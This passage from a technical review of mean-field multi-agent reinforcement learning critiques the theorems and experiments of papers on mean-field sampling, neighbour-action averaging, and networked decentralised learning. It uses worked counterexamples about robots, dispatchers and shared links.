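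Without a shared shock, the infinite population's average stays at 0, and the mean-field simulator returns a cost of zero for every L. The gradient is therefore also zero, so a method that starts at L = 0 stays there. With 100 agents, this policy's cost is more than six times the minimum. The right gain can be learned from the population simulator, because random fluctuations move the average, but the signal is only of order 1/N. Starting the mean-field simulator from many different distributions solves the problem with little extra effort, because the planner then learns to correct deviations that an infinite population would not produce on its own.

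Training in a population simulator can also adapt the policy to a particular N. In the earlier example of a shared and a private link, the best mean-field policy uses the shared link with probability 0.4. For 10 senders who draw independently, the best probability is 0.389. Switching to it raises the average reward by only 0.0001, whereas those senders lose 0.024 to random fluctuations. Training on the exact population size would therefore bring little benefit in this example.

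### Observing only k agents

The planner may be unable to observe every agent. *Mean-Field Sampling for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Anand, Karmarkar and Qu, 2024) studies a global agent, such as a dispatcher, together with n local agents. Its algorithm first solves the problem with the global agent and only k local agents. In the full population, the global agent then samples k local agents at each step and acts as if there were no others. Each local agent likewise samples k − 1 other local agents.

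The size of the Q-table depends on k instead of n. The model is narrower than general mean-field control because local agents may affect one another only through the global agent. It excludes direct congestion, for example, where one agent's reward depends on how many others use the same link.

Theorem 4.4 states that the learned policy's value is, with high probability, within

(r / (1 − γ)²) · √( (n − k + 1)/(2nk) · ln(40 r |S||A||A_g| k^(|A| + 1/2) / (1 − γ)²) ) + 4/√k

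of the optimum. Here r is the largest reward, |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions of a local agent, and |A_g| is the number of actions of the global agent. Apart from the logarithm, the bound falls as 1/√k.

The proof first shows that the Q-functions of the small and the full problem differ by at most a constant times the distance between the sample's distribution and the population's. It then bounds this distance, and finally adds up the loss from acting on the sample at each step. The second step wrongly sets the total variation distance equal to half the largest error in any one share, when it is at least as large as that error. Correcting this changes the constant but not the rate in k.

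A more serious problem is that separate samples can lead to incompatible plans. Suppose a charging station is about to open in zone A or zone B, and a very large population of robots is split evenly between the two. Robots receive a reward of 1 per step when they are in the same zone as the station, and lose 0.01 when they change zones. The best plan is for the station and all the robots to go to the same zone. A robot that samples an odd number k of robots, including itself, sees a majority in one zone, and the plan for k robots is to gather there. But about half the robots see a majority in A and half in B, so one step later half of them are in the wrong zone, however large k is, provided that n is much larger. The published bound would go to zero as k grows, so the theorem cannot be right in general for agents that sample separately. The problem disappears if the dispatcher draws one sample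 and broadcasts the plan.

Even without this problem, the printed bound is loose. With γ = 0.9, rewards between 0 and 1, and four local states and two actions for each kind of agent, the bound falls below 10, the largest possible value, only when k exceeds about 1,500.

Anand and colleagues also point out that setting k proportional to log n makes the training time polylogarithmic in n. The error bound then falls only as 1/√(log n), so increasing n from a thousand to a million reduces the bound by 29%.

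The experiments are small. In a grid-world task with 8 local agents, the reward rose steadily as the sample size k approached 8, and smaller samples reduced it only slightly. In a congestion task with 8 and 50 agents, rewards rose with k and training time grew quickly with k. The theorem does not cover this second task, because the task's global state is the rounded average of the local states, whereas local agents in the theorem's model cannot influence the global state.

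### A dispatcher who sees a sample

Anand and Karmarkar change what the agents observe so that only the global agent samples k local agents, while each local agent acts on its own state and the global state. All local agents therefore respond to the same global state instead of to separate samples that could conflict.

Training alternates between the global agent and the local agents. The global agent learns its best response to a fixed local policy, and the local agents then learn their best response to the new global policy. The algorithm keeps a change only if it raises the estimated value by more than a set tolerance.

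Because the local policy is fixed while the global agent learns, the global agent's table has to record only how many sampled agents are in each state, not their actions. For k = 35, five states and three actions, there are 82,251 possible counts of states, compared with about 7 × 10^11 counts of state-action pairs.

Theorem 4.8 shows that the algorithm reaches an approximate Nash equilibrium, where neither side can gain much by changing its policy alone. This guarantee is weaker than optimality, because such an equilibrium can be poor even if everyone shares the same goal. Suppose robots earn 10 per step if they and the station are in zone A, 1 if they are all in zone B, and nothing if they are apart. If everyone is in B, neither the dispatcher nor the robots can gain by moving alone, so training can stop at a tenth of the best reward.

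In the main experiment, a dispatcher chose which of five zones to prioritise for 1,000 robots, with γ = 0.95 and k between 1 and 50. Rewards generally rose with k, as did the running time. With k = 35, the dispatcher sent resources to the most crowded zone more than twice as often as with k = 1.

A second experiment placed 500 robots on a line, with 55% in one cluster and 45% in another, and used neural networks instead of tables. Rewards again increased with k, but by less and less. Large samples still help here because a majority vote among more robots is more likely to identify the larger cluster. At the start, the calculated probability is 55% for k = 1, about 73% for k = 35 and about 83% for k = 75.

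These results illustrate the benefit of a larger sample, but Anand and Karmarkar acknowledge that the simulations test the qualitative trade-off rather than the theorem's conservative constants. With γ = 0.95 and the first experiment's settings, the theorem's tolerance falls below the largest possible value only if k exceeds about 340,000, far more than the 1,000 robots available. Both experiments keep the population size fixed, and the only outside baseline the paper mentions is a policy that acts at random.

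### Averaging the neighbours' actions

The method in *Mean Field Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Yang et al., 2018) is also called "mean field", but it does not depend on the limit described in this reference. It gives each agent its own Q-function of the state, the agent's own action and the average action of its neighbours.

Their starting point is that an agent's Q-function is an average of pairwise terms, one for each neighbour. They then replace each neighbour's action with the average action. If the pairwise terms are linear in the neighbour's action, this is exact even for two neighbours. Otherwise the error depends on how much the neighbours' actions differ and need not shrink as their number grows. Suppose half the neighbours choose −1 and half choose 1, and each pairwise term is minus the square of the neighbour's action. The true average is −1, but the average action is 0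 and gives 0, whether there are two neighbours or two million. (Coding each action as a separate category avoids this particular error, because the average is then the full distribution of actions.)

Anand and colleagues attribute an approximation error of order 1/√n to both this method and that of Gu and colleagues. That rate comes from the law of large numbers for a population that follows a common policy, and the pairwise argument does not establish it.

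The method also doesn't specify whether each agent maximises its own reward or the population's average reward. If each maximises its own, the senders in the two-link example end up at the game's equilibrium instead of the planner's optimum. If they maximise the average, one sender among 100 changes it by at most about 0.012 when it switches links, so the effect of its own action is hard to detect among everyone else's. This is the credit-assignment problem, and it gets worse as the population grows.

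### Learning inside one running population

A central planner, a simulator and the ability to restart the system are all unavailable in some applications, such as a swarm of robots already at work. Benjamin and Abate (2025), in *Networked Communication for Decentralised Cooperative Agents in Mean-Field Control*, let the agents learn from one continuous run. Each trains its own neural network and exchanges messages with nearby agents for three purposes:

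- To estimate the population's distribution.
- To estimate the average reward. Agents pass on every reward they have heard of, labelled with its owner so that none counts twice. On a ring, for example, an agent knows 25 rewards after 12 rounds.
- To spread good policies. Agents try out their updated policies for a number of steps, send neighbours the network's parameters and the reward they collected, and are more likely to adopt policies that did well.

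Three theorems compare this scheme with centralised and independent learning. The centralised version sends one arbitrary agent's update to everyone. The networked agents choose among N updates, so in expectation they get a better one if their estimates are accurate and they eventually agree on a single policy. If the quality of the updates were independent and normally distributed, the best of 100 would be about 2.5 standard deviations above the average. This benefit of a large population comes from parallel search, not the mean-field limit, and a central learner that tested all N updates could obtain it too.

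The agents rank policies by individual reward, which can conflict with the common goal. At the planner's optimum in the two-link example, senders on the shared link earn more reward than those on the private one. The policies that use the shared link most often therefore rank highest, and spreading them makes the link more congested. The theorems exclude such cases by assuming that a policy's return rises with a base quality that doesn't depend on how many others use it. For tasks that reward diversity, the comparison with independent learning also assumes that gains in quality outweigh any loss of diversity.

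Benjamin and Abate ran experiments on six grid-world tasks. Two required agents to gather or to agree on a target, and the other four, including dispersing, rewarded diverse behaviour. Networked agents outperformed centralised ones in most experiments, and in one class of task a smaller communication radius could help.

The centralised and independent baselines were modified versions of the same algorithm, so these experiments do not measure how a mean-field policy compares with current general-purpose multi-agent algorithms as N grows. The subsampling experiments do not measure this either. The direct comparisons discussed here, Gu and colleagues' traffic test and Hu and colleagues' graphon experiments, are older. A new test on a problem with few states and actions could include the exact optimum from the count table, which would show how far each algorithm's reward falls below the optimum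 at each N, as well as which algorithm does best.
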